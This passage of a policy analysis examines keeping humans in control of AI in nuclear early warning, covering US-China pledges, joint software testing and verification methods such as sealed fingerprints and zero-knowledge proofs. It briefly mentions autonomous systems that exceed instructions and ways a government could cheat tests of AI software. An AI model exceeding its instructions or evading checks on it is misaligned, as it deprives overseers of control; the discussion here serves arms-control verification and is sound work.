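An AI Frontiers article argues that Biden and Xi gave up nothing by promising to keep humans in control, because neither would ever have considered the alternative. In its view, political leaders would not hand over the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power than elected ones. In China, Xi holds the authority to launch as chairman of the Central Military Commission. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 published requests by the Chinese military for AI products, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It concludes that diplomats should focus on arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that shorten decision times.

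The argument accounts for leaders' vanity better than for their incentives. A government that fears a strike on its leadership may want to guarantee retaliation even if nobody is alive to order it, and Soviet designers considered a fully automatic Perimeter for that reason. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment suggests that an automated threat might also be useful for coercion. The Chinese requests are weak evidence, because a military is unlikely to advertise its nuclear command software. Still, the article is probably right that outright delegation is the least likely of the dangers.

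The other criticism is that pledges make people feel safer than they are. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, writes that most people who think about AI and nuclear weapons think first of leaders outsourcing their judgement to a machine, and that Biden and Xi addressed this problem. A public that believes the two leaders solved it may stop asking about the warning system. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another to account. In an interview in the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, the political scientist Sheena Greitens asked Michael Horowitz whether such commitments might be merely tactical, since any use of AI in nuclear command is so hard to verify.

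Defenders mostly accept these points and argue that a limited promise can lead to a more substantial one. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that the agreement with China was a "valuable first step" with much work left to do. Their employer, CNAS (2026), had called for Trump to reaffirm the commitment in Beijing in May 2026 and move the subject to working-level experts. Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal that Trump and Xi extend the promise to other nuclear powers and have officials work out how to implement and verify it.

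The promise has had some of these effects inside the United States, where commanders repeat it to Congress and Congress has written part of it into law. A Pentagon official who objects to an automated system can now point to a written policy. Support also crosses party lines. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, supports a limited use of AI but expresses the same concern about reducing human involvement in launch decisions.

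The record between governments is poorer. In the two years after Lima, Washington and Beijing did not hold the detailed talks that their promise was supposed to make possible, and Russia did not make the same promise. Those years included a change of administration in Washington and a trade war, so they are not a fair test of the promise. But the detargeting promises led to nothing more detailed in more than two decades.

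A promise that described working practice would probably satisfy both camps. The European Leadership Network sets three minimum conditions: decision-makers must know when AI has generated an assessment, must be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and must have the authority and time to disregard it. The first two would apply directly to a warning centre, and an operator who saw only a single confidence score could not meet the second. The third depends on the alert posture as well as the software, because a plan to launch on warning leaves decision-makers little time. Kimball would add regular reports by each military on the AI it uses in nuclear operations, and talks on "firebreaks", technical barriers that stop an AI-enabled action from leading to nuclear escalation.

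### The Brookings proposals of September 2026

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, contains the most detailed ideas that American and Chinese experts have put forward together. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University each wrote a set, which includes the limits on AI cyberattacks described earlier. Both belong to a dialogue that began in 2019 and helps inform official talks.

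Sisson's rule that only humans may start AI-enabled cyberattacks would protect strategically important infrastructure as well as nuclear command systems. According to AsiaOne, she is concerned about autonomous systems that malfunction, exceed their instructions or fall under someone else's control. The rule would require human control before a crisis reaches a leader, at the stage when an intruding program might disable or corrupt a warning network.

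Besides the red line against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, Jiang proposes one against AI deciding independently to use nuclear weapons, which restates the Lima agreement as a prohibition. Jiang would also protect energy, finance and healthcare networks, and wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In Jiang's example, a defensive program responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates in kind before anyone understands what happened. The hotline would probably have the same weakness as the existing ones to Beijing, where a response "may take days if not longer", according to Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University.

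Jiang's most useful idea for early warning is the shared definition of "meaningful human control". The two governments could test a definition on a few cases without revealing anything about their own systems. They could ask whether a human has kept control if a program raises the alert level of missile crews and an officer has two minutes to cancel the change, or if an officer approves every alarm and has never rejected one. Each side would learn more from the answers than from another affirmation of the principle.

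Sisson had earlier proposed that the two countries rank the risks of military AI. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao recommends this exercise as a way to start with technical discussions. Early-warning software should rank near the top, and an agreed ranking would at least put it on the agenda of official talks.

Those talks would be easier for China to arrange than for the United States. China has assigned AI to the Foreign Ministry department that already handles nuclear weapons and missiles, whereas in Washington the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share the subject with other agencies. The September summit took up the incident channel, an idea close to Jiang's, but none of the red lines.

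## Exchanging safety and testing methods

A promise to keep humans in control does not make the software they use more reliable. Rival governments could try to improve it by teaching each other how to find faults, but they would have to do so without exposing their systems. The United States faced a similar problem in 1962, when it wanted the Soviet Union to take better care of its nuclear weapons.

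### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon so that nobody can arm it without the right code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe because many of the weapons were on allied bases where a few American guards were the main protection against misuse.

That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at the University of Michigan, knowing that Soviet officials would hear of it. He explained their purpose and argued that precautions against accidental war served both sides, since a rogue Soviet officer could destroy an American city just as the Soviet leadership could.

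The United States disclosed that the locks existed, what they were for and roughly how they worked. It withheld the circuits, the codes and the features that stop a thief from bypassing the lock. There is no good evidence that Soviet engineers copied the idea. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to distrust officers with nuclear weapons, and Bruce Blair later judged that their controls over strategic missiles were stricter than American ones. But the speech carried little risk for the United States, so it did not need to achieve much to be worthwhile.

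The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that rivals can share a simple safety idea with little trust, but that sharing the later warhead locks, which engineers built deep into the weapon, requires long exchanges between specialists who know each other.

### The Russian and Chinese laboratories

Such exchanges became possible with Russia when the Soviet Union collapsed. American and Russian weapons laboratories began visiting each other in 1992, mainly because Washington feared that Russia could no longer guard its warheads and nuclear materials. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos laboratory at the time, recommends starting with basic science, because scientists who have run an experiment together find it easier to discuss security. The two sides also worked as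 peers, with experience from 1,054 American and 715 Soviet nuclear tests. The laboratories helped Russian institutes track and protect plutonium and uranium, and the US government supplied armoured blankets and safer railcars for moving warheads. Russia ended most of the joint security work in late 2014, after the seizure of Crimea.

China asked for help earlier and received much less. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with coded locks, and he took the request to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reading is questionable, because the treaty forbids handing over nuclear weapons and helping states without them to make them, but China already had its own. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.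 By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had helped China with locks.

American and Chinese laboratories began a formal joint programme in 1994. The State Department confined it to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Its high point was a week in June 1998 when the two sides demonstrated a system for protecting nuclear materials at an institute in Beijing.

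The programme collapsed in 1999 over the Cox Report, in which a US House committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, but thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to assess the value of the laboratory contacts, including for safety and command and control. Congress largely ignored this advice, and that October it barred the Pentagon from exchanges that would inappropriately expose the Chinese military to certain subjects, among them nuclear operations, surveillance and military space operations. A talk about testing warning software could easily involve all three.

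China also cut off contact with the laboratories. When Hecker tried to revive the contacts in 2004, the general in charge of Chinese weapons research wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The general held out because the Cox Report had humiliated him and his colleagues too. It had led many Chinese people to believe that their celebrated weapons scientists had relied on stolen work.

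Some civilian cooperation survived. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories helped secure radioactive materials at eight sites in China. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes joint work between Stanford and Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020, much of it on preventing nuclear terrorism. According to NTI, an American non-profit organisation, strategic competition had derailed official engagement on nuclear security by 2026, though experts still met unofficially near Beijing that July.

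### What governments could share about warning software

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the case of the coded locks to AI. Washington might again want, in its own interest, to make a competitor's technology safer, but technical help could also advance Chinese AI. RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss risk-management procedures and incident reports than to cooperate on technical work.

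A warning program allows a similar division between the idea and the design.

| What a government could share | What it would keep back |
|---|---|
| Its definition of a failure | How often its own system fails |
| Its test procedure | The program and the real sensor settings |
| Its method for measuring false alarms under spoofing | The tricks that fooled its own system |
| Its rules for switching a program off | The exact thresholds |
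| Lessons from past accidents | Details of equipment still in use |
| The scope of a fail-safe review, and faults since repaired | Faults not yet repaired |

Definitions matter more than they seem to. With a record like the American one of 1979 and 1980, one government could report 147 false alarms and another four, depending on which level of conference call it counted. (Some of the 147 were real missile launches that turned out to be harmless, which is another thing the definition would have to settle.)

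Switch-off rules would require officers to stop using a fused assessment under set conditions and return to the separate satellite and radar feeds. These conditions might include any disagreement between the two feeds and the first thirty days after an update, while the new version runs in the background. In the hypothetical Taiwan crisis, engineers had updated the program four days before it reported five missiles, so the thirty-day rule would have kept that report off the officers' main display. A rival that knew the exact thresholds could try to force the program off, so governments should share the kind of rule but not the numbers.

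Fail-safe reviews are the most sensitive item to exchange. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the best-known American review in 1990. Led by former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, it looked for ways someone might launch a weapon without authority. According to Blair, the review found that hackers might have been able to send a false launch order through the navy's radio network, and it led the navy to put coded locks on its submarine missiles by 1997. In the defence act for 2022, Congress ordered a new review that also covers the warning system.

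After repairing a fault like the navy's, a government could tell its rivals about it so that they could check for the same weakness. Intelligence agencies might object, because weaknesses in a rival's network are useful to them. But others may be able to exploit the same weaknesses, and a forged launch order in Russia or China would be a disaster for the United States.

### A test on invented launches

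A joint test could use synthetic data instead of recordings from real sensors. Engineers from the two countries would write a simulator for an imaginary satellite and radar, using published physics for missile exhaust, clouds and radar echoes. Each military would then take the simulator home, privately replace the imaginary sensors with its own, and run its own program on the simulated data. Neither would have to report a score. The countries would share a way of finding faults, much as the Americans shared methods for locking nuclear weapons.

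The scenes should include ordinary launches, unusual sunlight, falling debris, broken equipment, exercise data that strays into the live feed, and deliberate spoofing. The procedure should report the worst result and how much effort the attack took, because an attacker chooses the method and an average can hide a serious weakness. If a program resists nine kinds of spoofing 999 times in 1,000 but fails against a tenth kind half the time, its average failure rate is about 5 per cent, yet an attacker who finds the tenth kind succeeds half the time.

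The same test could reveal whether two sensors still fail independently. Suppose engineers run ten million harmless scenes through the satellite program and the radar program, and each raises a false alarm in 1,000 of them. If the errors are unrelated, the programs will probably never be wrong about the same scene. If they are wrong together about ten times, about 1 in 100 of each program's errors has a shared cause. In the earlier illustration, that overlap cut the chance that a joint alarm was real from about 99 per cent to 49 per cent.

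Officers need testing as well as the software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends measuring errors on data close to real use, simulating attacks, and testing operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. A crew could handle a few hundred simulated alarms, half shown with separate sensor results and half with a single fused score. Even this small trial would reveal the difference if the crew wrongly accepted 1 per cent of the false alarms with separate results and 10 per cent with the fused score.

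The simulated scenes would still leave out events that nobody anticipated, like the sunlight that caused a Soviet false alarm in 1983. Writing the scenes jointly would help, because American, Chinese and Russian engineers have seen different accidents and would overlook different events.

### The table-top exercise of 2023

The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian research group, tried out some of these ideas in an exercise sponsored by the State Department. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes how policy specialists and AI researchers played national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. In each round they had to decide about a deeper use of AI. The rounds covered its initial introduction and a rival's attempt to catch up, then data fusion and decision support, then attacks on the decision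 support, and finally targeting.

The players made testing a top priority for every system they saw, and they worried that a rival in a hurry would skip it. They thought common test procedures would let governments "speak in the same language" about how well a system performs, and that a more reliable nuclear system in any country lowers the risk of war. But they also thought a government that shared too much about its methods would help its rival build better systems. The technical players believed common standards were possible without giving away sensitive methods.

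The specialists did not always understand one another. The AI researchers used "explainable" to refer to techniques for making a model's workings visible, while policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its answer. Two governments could sign a standard for explainable software and mean different things by it, and translation into Chinese or Russian could add to the confusion.

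The players trusted human sources more than machine sources. This seems to contradict the fear of automation bias, but the players were advisers with time to argue about unfamiliar software. A warning crew that has watched the same program perform well for a year may behave very differently. Some players were willing to leave AI systems running during a crisis to measure their accuracy, without relying on the output. That would be risky if officers could see the output, because an attack warning is hard to ignore.

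The report doesn't give the number of players, and the exercise is better evidence of what worries specialists than of how governments would behave. Wehsener and colleagues also note that Moscow and Beijing had largely avoided discussing the subject. Their proposals range from a public statement that the United States will follow its own test standards, to sharing test standards with allies and potentially with adversaries, to a multilateral standard with inspections.

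### Whether a better test makes a better weapon

The history of nuclear testing gives some support to the players' worry about helping a rival. According to Hecker, who draws on work by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, China's last tests, between 1992 and 1996, served both safety and weapons research. The resulting warheads were safer but also smaller and lighter, and the lower weight later allowed China to put several on one missile.

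Warning software has the same problem to a lesser degree. A program that picks missiles out of clutter can also guide interceptors, so a test of tracking accuracy would improve missile defences. Tests of false alarms, shared errors and screen design would help interceptors much less, which is a reason to limit the exchange to those subjects. This is a narrower limit than RAND's preference for avoiding technical matters.

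Better warning would also make launch on warning more practical for China. An American planner who hoped to destroy Chinese silos in a surprise attack would see that as a disadvantage. For everyone else, the larger danger is that China adopts the posture anyway, with poorly tested software. The more serious risk of exchanging test methods is that officers will trust a program too readily because it has passed an international test. Pavel Podvig objected to upgrading Russian warning systems out of a similar concern about excessive trust. Publishing the test's known gaps along with its procedure would reduce this risk a little.

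In the 1990s Chinese laboratories were trying to catch up, and the Americans feared giving away more than they gained. China now has strong AI researchers of its own, so it would learn less from an exchange of safety and testing methods and could contribute more.

### The plan of 2026

In his November speech, Bessent said he expected Washington and Beijing to use their new dialogue on AI to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, ChinaTechNews reported. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* also described human oversight as part of the talks. Neither government has published a list of methods or said which agencies would take part.

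The wording fits commercial models. A military never releases its warning program, and a program that sorts radar tracks may be far too small to count as an advanced model. The wording could still apply to early warning indirectly if a military uses a commercial model to summarise warnings or rank options for its commanders. A shared method for checking whether such a model invents facts or leans towards escalation would then be relevant to nuclear decision support, regardless of what the negotiators intended.

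The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants the two governments to begin with tests for extreme risks, which it compares to crash tests for cars. It notes that such tests are immature and mostly unstandardised in both countries, and that developers keep changing models after release. Brookings prefers a modest exchange of technical practice, including reliability failures, to a negotiated deal. Discussing such failures would be the easiest way to bring up warning software without asking either military to discuss its nuclear forces.

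According to Asia Society, the people in the United States and China who know most about testing models often have little authority, and the officials with authority lack the expertise. No single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models. The Pentagon and the Chinese military would have to use any test for warning software, but they are even further removed from talks led by a treasury secretary.

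Scientists outside government could start on their own, because the simulator models imaginary sensors and needs no secret data. The physicist Yang Fujia, who arranged many of the early visits between Los Alamos and China's weapons scientists, told Hecker in 1994 that a visitor who came as a scientist could deal directly with the Chinese weapons academy, while one who came as an official would have to go through the government in Beijing. He said there should be "no mixing" of the two.

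## What verification would require

If China told the United States that its warning software had passed a joint test, American officials could not check this from outside, and Chinese officials could not check the same claim from Washington. During the Cold War, each superpower could check much of what the other promised about missiles, because missiles are large, take months to build and often stand where satellites can photograph them.

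### Missiles and programs

The United States and the Soviet Union could check compliance with the 1972 SALT limits by satellite. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, and they attribute the later success to better satellites. Mobile missiles needed closer inspection because crews could move them at night, so the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, allowed on-site inspections. One banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25 but carried different warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the neutron detector that inspectors used to tell them apart. They see no equivalent instrument for AI, because research into how neural networks work internally has not yet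 produced evidence that all specialists would accept.

New START's verification combined satellites, declared numbers and on-site inspections. Each side could make 18 inspections a year and count the warheads on missiles its inspectors picked at random, according to *Verification Compliance and Enforcement* (2015). Random selection made even a few inspections effective. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten counts would expose the cheating about 65 per cent of the time, and twenty counts about 88 per cent.

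Such methods depend on a missile staying much the same after it is counted. The owner of a program can copy it without building anything and replace it in minutes, so inspecting it one day reveals little about what will be running the next. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, adds that inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code it is actually running, and that a determined cheat could easily disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

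*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the researcher Mauricio Baker's more hopeful argument that governments might reduce the difficulties to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before by focusing on chips, which are physical objects. This is plausible for large models trained on thousands of chips. Focusing on chips helps much less with a program that sorts radar tracks, which might run on a single server.

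Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the difference between missiles and software more generally in *Dual Use Deception*, which compares 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Long-range missiles are easy to tell from civilian technology and have few uses, and states have limited them repeatedly. Drones, cyber weapons and space systems are hard to tell from civilian technology and have many uses, and agreements on them have almost always failed. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it.

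### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman argue that the need for monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a military advantage. If no level of access meets both conditions, the governments cannot reach a deal, even when both would prefer one.

A state may obstruct inspections to protect its leader rather than to hide a violation, as Iraq appears to have done in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein's officials obstructed inspectors mostly at presidential palaces and at the office that handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had people in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Likewise, if China refused to open a warning centre, the refusal would be little evidence of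 whether the software inside complied with a promise.

To prove that its program never raises an alert without radar confirmation, a government would have to show how the program weighs each sensor. With that information, a rival would know which radar to jam to hide an attack and which readings to fake to cause a false alarm. Better instruments do not necessarily ease this problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that the same satellites and AI that improve monitoring can also improve espionage.

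Coe and Vaynman also work out when a promise can survive without inspections. Leaving out the discount they apply to future benefits, a state keeps its promise if

[q + d × (1 − q)] × V ≥ q × G − c

where q is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, d the chance that the rival detects the attempt first, V the value of the agreement compared with having none, G the gain from successful cheating and c its cost. With invented numbers, let V be 1, G be 5 and q be 0.1. For missiles, d might be 0.6 and c 0.1. The left side is then 0.64 and the right side 0.4, so the promise holds. For software, d might be 0.02 and c zero. The left side falls to about 0.12, the right side rises to 0.5, and the promise fails.

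The software case is worse because the model assumes that everyone finds out once cheating has succeeded, but new software in a bunker can stay secret for years. Without that assumption, the left side drops to about 0.02, and the promise holds only if cheating brings almost no net gain.

### One green light

In the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eased the trade-off between verification and secrecy by limiting what inspectors could see. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The two sides settled on continuous monitoring of one plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

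Inspectors face a harder version of this problem when a country dismantles a warhead. The owner must prove that the object in the container is a real warhead without revealing its design. In 1989 American scientists took a radiation detector aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea and measured the gamma rays from a warhead. The readings showed that nuclear material was present, but a full set of readings also contains clues to the design.

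An information barrier is a device that takes the secret measurement, processes it inside a closed box and releases a single answer. Britain and Norway began developing one together in 2007, according to Mykkeltveit (2012), who says the aim was a robust, simple and fairly cheap system. Hoibraten (2011) says it had a gamma-ray detector and a control unit, which showed a green light if fissile material was present and a red light if not. The two countries agreed on one design and each built a prototype. They did not use a real warhead, and a cobalt source stood in for the fissile material. In June 2009 the teams rehearsed an inspection around the dismantling of one notional warhead, after a visit to negotiate the scope, according to the UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*.

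The owner of the warhead may still fear that someone has hidden a recorder in the box, and the inspector may fear that the owner has rigged the light. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a way to address the first fear by never recording the secret. *ZKPs* (2020) explains a simplified version that uses photographic film. The owner supplies two films in sealed boxes, each already exposed with the negative image of a warhead. One film goes behind the template, or "golden copy", which both sides accept as a genuine warhead, and the other goes behind the object under test. Radiation passing through each object then adds the positive image. If the objects match, both films turn a uniform grey and reveal nothing about the design.

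An owner with a fake would have to prepare a different film for it. Since the inspector randomly chooses which film goes behind which object, the fake passes a round half the time. It passes all ten independent rounds about once in 1,000 attempts.

The method depends on a genuine template, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) stresses. A fake template would make fake warheads look genuine. Persbo and Bjorningstad add that inspectors may well spot a fake weapon but are unlikely to confirm that a country has declared all its warheads. Research continues, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) mentions recent work at the China Institute of Atomic Energy on a zero-knowledge check that uses deep learning.

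For warning software, the template would be a sealed copy of the program, and a light would show whether the software passed a test. Inspectors would still need to know that the sealed copy matches the program in the command post and that no other program is running beside it.

### Four claims a government might make

"A human makes the decision" is the hardest of the four commitments to define. An automatic launch order would clearly break it. A more likely failure is that a leader has only the software's recommendation to go on, which the existing pledges would allow. Evidence of compliance would come from the warning screens, the drill records and the number of times crews have rejected the software's assessment, which few people outside the warning staff see. A government could cheat just by changing the software's settings, or break the commitment unintentionally if its officers gradually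 stopped questioning what they saw on the screen. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds no active talks among the major nuclear powers on enforcing the principle, so negotiators would have to start by deciding what counts as a breach.

A pledge that "no AI output alone can raise an alert" is better because it refers to a specific event. If a program puts forces on alert by itself, launchers may leave their garages and crews may start engines. A rival's satellites can see some of this, but not whether a person or a program caused it. Evidence of the cause is in the command post's wiring. Kimball's proposed firebreaks could help if engineers built them as hardware. For example, the alert circuit could stay open until an officer turns a key at a console that receives only the separate radar feed. An inspector could examine the key and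 circuit without reading any code. To cheat, the host would have to run a second cable around the switch or order the officer always to turn the key, and some staff would know in either case.

Of the four claims, "this model passed this test" is best suited to a joint procedure, since both sides can watch the test. The host could cheat by submitting a program it never intends to use, by training the program on the test scenes beforehand, or by changing it afterward. The visitors would see the score but would not know which program the host's engineers had installed.

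The United States, China and Russia all have the skills to break a promise not to enter each other's networks, and the evidence of a violation would be in the accuser's own computers. Defenders would have to find traces such as stolen passwords, altered files or hidden code. Wehsener and colleagues advise militaries to assume that someone has already broken into nuclear command systems. They cite the Stuxnet attack, which reached Iranian centrifuges on a network cut off from the internet, and the 2020 hack that exploited a software supplier, SolarWinds. Because intruders can be this hard to keep out and detect, finding none proves little. A government that does find an intruder must still work out who sent it, and publishing the proof would show the culprit how to avoid detection next time. An accused government could prove its innocence only by opening its intelligence agencies to a rival.

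The last claim also conflicts with checking the others, because the most direct way for Washington to learn what software runs in a Chinese command post without Beijing's help would be to break into the network.

### Declarations and drills

A declaration would state which steps of the warning process use AI, which person approves each result and what happens when sensors disagree. A government can write whatever it likes, so the declaration would prove nothing by itself, but other governments could check it against later evidence, as the United States and Russia did with the numbers declared under New START. Persbo and Bjorningstad recommend that inspectors have a firm right to choose some of the items, activities and people they examine, which would stop the host from showing them only a perfect example prepared in advance.

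The European Leadership Network wants states to consider how to reassure one another that AI will not determine decisions on nuclear use. Letting foreign officers watch a crew handle false alarms in a drill is probably the most direct way. European states have let foreign officers observe large military exercises since the 1980s. Visitors to a training centre could bring twenty invented alarms, see whether the crew received separate satellite and radar results, and time how long an officer took to reject a false one.

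A visit to watch a drill would be what the British and Norwegian teams called managed access, in which people without security clearance enter a sensitive facility under an agreed protocol. The host could cover screens and replace real sensor settings with invented ones. It could also stage the drill, using a handpicked crew and a console it uses nowhere else. A staged drill would still have some value, because the host would have to train the crew in good procedure to perform it.

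### Witnessed tests and sealed copies

In a witnessed test, the host runs its program in a closed room on scenes both sides have agreed on. The visitors should draw the scenes by lot that morning from a much larger pool, so that the host cannot train the program on the right answers. Seeing every answer would show the visitors where the program fails, so a barrier modelled on the warhead device would count the errors and light a single lamp, green if the total stayed below an agreed limit.

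Even the lamp can leak information, because a visitor who filled a whole round with one type of decoy would learn from its colour whether that decoy works. Each round therefore has to mix many kinds of scene, and the two sides have to limit the number of rounds. The host must also trust that nobody has hidden a radio in the box, which is why Britain and Norway designed theirs together.

To tie the result to a particular program, the host can take a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short string that a standard formula computes from the whole file. Changing even one character of the program changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the program from the string. The two sides would record the fingerprint at the test and lock a copy of the program in a safe with seals from both governments. An inspector could later ask the command post for the fingerprint of the installed version and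 compare it with the recorded one.

The weakness is that a dishonest host could program its own computer to display the expected string. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the same difficulty with commercial models, where an evaluator must establish that the tested model is also the one in use. They think more access can partly replace technology. Inspectors would not have to trust the host's display if they could remove a disk at random and read it on a jointly built machine, but few militaries would hand over a disk from a working command post.

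Every software update would also change the fingerprint, so the host would need to announce each update and repeat the test. A military that patches its software twice a year might tolerate this, but one that patches it weekly would not.

Cryptographic fingerprints may be more useful after an accident. A government could give its rivals a fingerprint of its warning log every day without disclosing any of the log. If it later blamed a software fault for a frightening alert, it could release the entries for that hour and prove that it had not changed them since. It could still have kept a false log from the start, but it would have had to invent the entries before knowing which hour would matter.

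### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the host can show that a program with a given fingerprint produced a given result on a given scene, without revealing anything else about the program. The inspector checks the proof on a separate computer and does not have to trust the host's machine.

The main obstacle has been the time needed to produce a proof. zkLLM, a system that Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published in 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Checking the proof took about four seconds. In 2025 the company Polyhedra reported a proving time of about 150 seconds for each word or part of a word from a model with 8 billion parameters. The two proving times come from different hardware and measure different things, so they do not show how much faster proving has become.

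A program that sorts radar tracks would be far smaller, closer in size to an image classifier. For one classifier with about 15 million parameters, the proving time per image fell from 88 seconds in 2021 to about 2 seconds in 2025, again on different systems. At 2 seconds a scene, one machine could prove the results of a 3,000-scene test in under two hours. Ten million scenes would take one machine about eight months, or a hundred machines a few days. Computing time is therefore a serious barrier for large language models that advise commanders, but a minor one for small sensor programs.

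Proof systems usually round a model's numbers first, so the program they verify may differ slightly from the one in service. The most important limit is that a proof can show that a program ran a calculation, but not that early-warning officers rely on that program.

### Chips and data centres

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out six layers of checks for large AI projects: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistle-blower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They limit the scheme to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and warn that cheats could probably get round the technical layers until research has advanced a good deal.

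Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests that states could track computing power in military AI in a similar spirit to nuclear material. A large training run is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity and moves so much data between chips. A warning program on one server uses so little power and moves so little data that there would be almost nothing to track.

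Inspecting a sample of AI chips is less likely to reveal tampering when only a few have been altered. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each chip to provide evidence of what the chip has done. Inspectors would examine about one device in a thousand to catch tampering during manufacture. If 1,000 devices had been altered, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only ten had been altered, which might be enough for a warning centre, the chance would be about 1 per cent.

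For military uses, they discuss a secret facility with no outside connection that would release only short statements of compliance, and a pair of processors, one built by each of two mutually suspicious countries, whose outputs must match. They concede that a state could stop the checks at any moment, and they leave open how to prevent it from swapping the chip when war begins. The two-processor design would also require each country to install the other's electronics in its warning centre, which neither the Pentagon nor the Chinese military is likely to do. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

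Most of the methods that suit a small classified system are simple: drills, fingerprints and witnessed tests. Zero-knowledge proofs also suit it because its programs are small.

### Whistle-blowers and intelligence

Human sources have exposed things that machines missed. Coe and Vaynman recount that inspectors found parts of Iraq's nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law fled the country over a family quarrel. People are also the best source on whether officers really question the software, which no instrument can measure.

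The chance of a leak depends on how many people know of a violation. If each of them had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it within ten years, exposure would be almost certain with 500 people and about 18 per cent likely with 20. Only a small, carefully vetted group may know how a warning program is set up, so whistle-blowing is likely to work less well there than in a large company.

An employee who reported a fault in nuclear warning software to a foreign government would be committing espionage in any of the three countries. Governments would find it easier to accept an internal office that protects employees who report faults, and to declare that it exists. Such an office might correct faults, but it would give rivals little assurance because they would hear nothing from it.

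### Which measures outsiders can check

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments manage behaviour when they cannot verify limits on a technology. Su and colleagues apply a similar argument to AI and nuclear weapons, and the measures that outsiders can check best concern visible conduct. With this approach, however, a state can respond only after a violation, which is tolerable for a reckless manoeuvre but useless for a mistaken launch.

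| Measure, from easiest to hardest to check | What a rival can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Launch notices | Time, place and flight path, with its own satellites and radars | Whether a warhead is a dummy |
| Rules for ships and aircraft, and promises not to attack fixed radars | Collisions, close passes and damage | Whether an incident was deliberate |
| Direct lines and the AI incident channel | Whether someone answers, through regular tests | Whether the message is true, and which incidents nobody reported |
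| Shared warning data | Reports on its own launches, and on others that it can detect | Deletions in a crisis |
| Common test standards | A witnessed result for a program with a known fingerprint | Whether that program is in use |
| No alert on AI output alone | Drills, physical switches and visible changes of readiness | Later rewiring, and why an alert began |
| No intrusion into command networks | Some of the intrusions into its own network | Intrusions that it misses, and often who was responsible |
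| Human control of the launch decision | Declarations and staged drills | How far the leader relied on the software |

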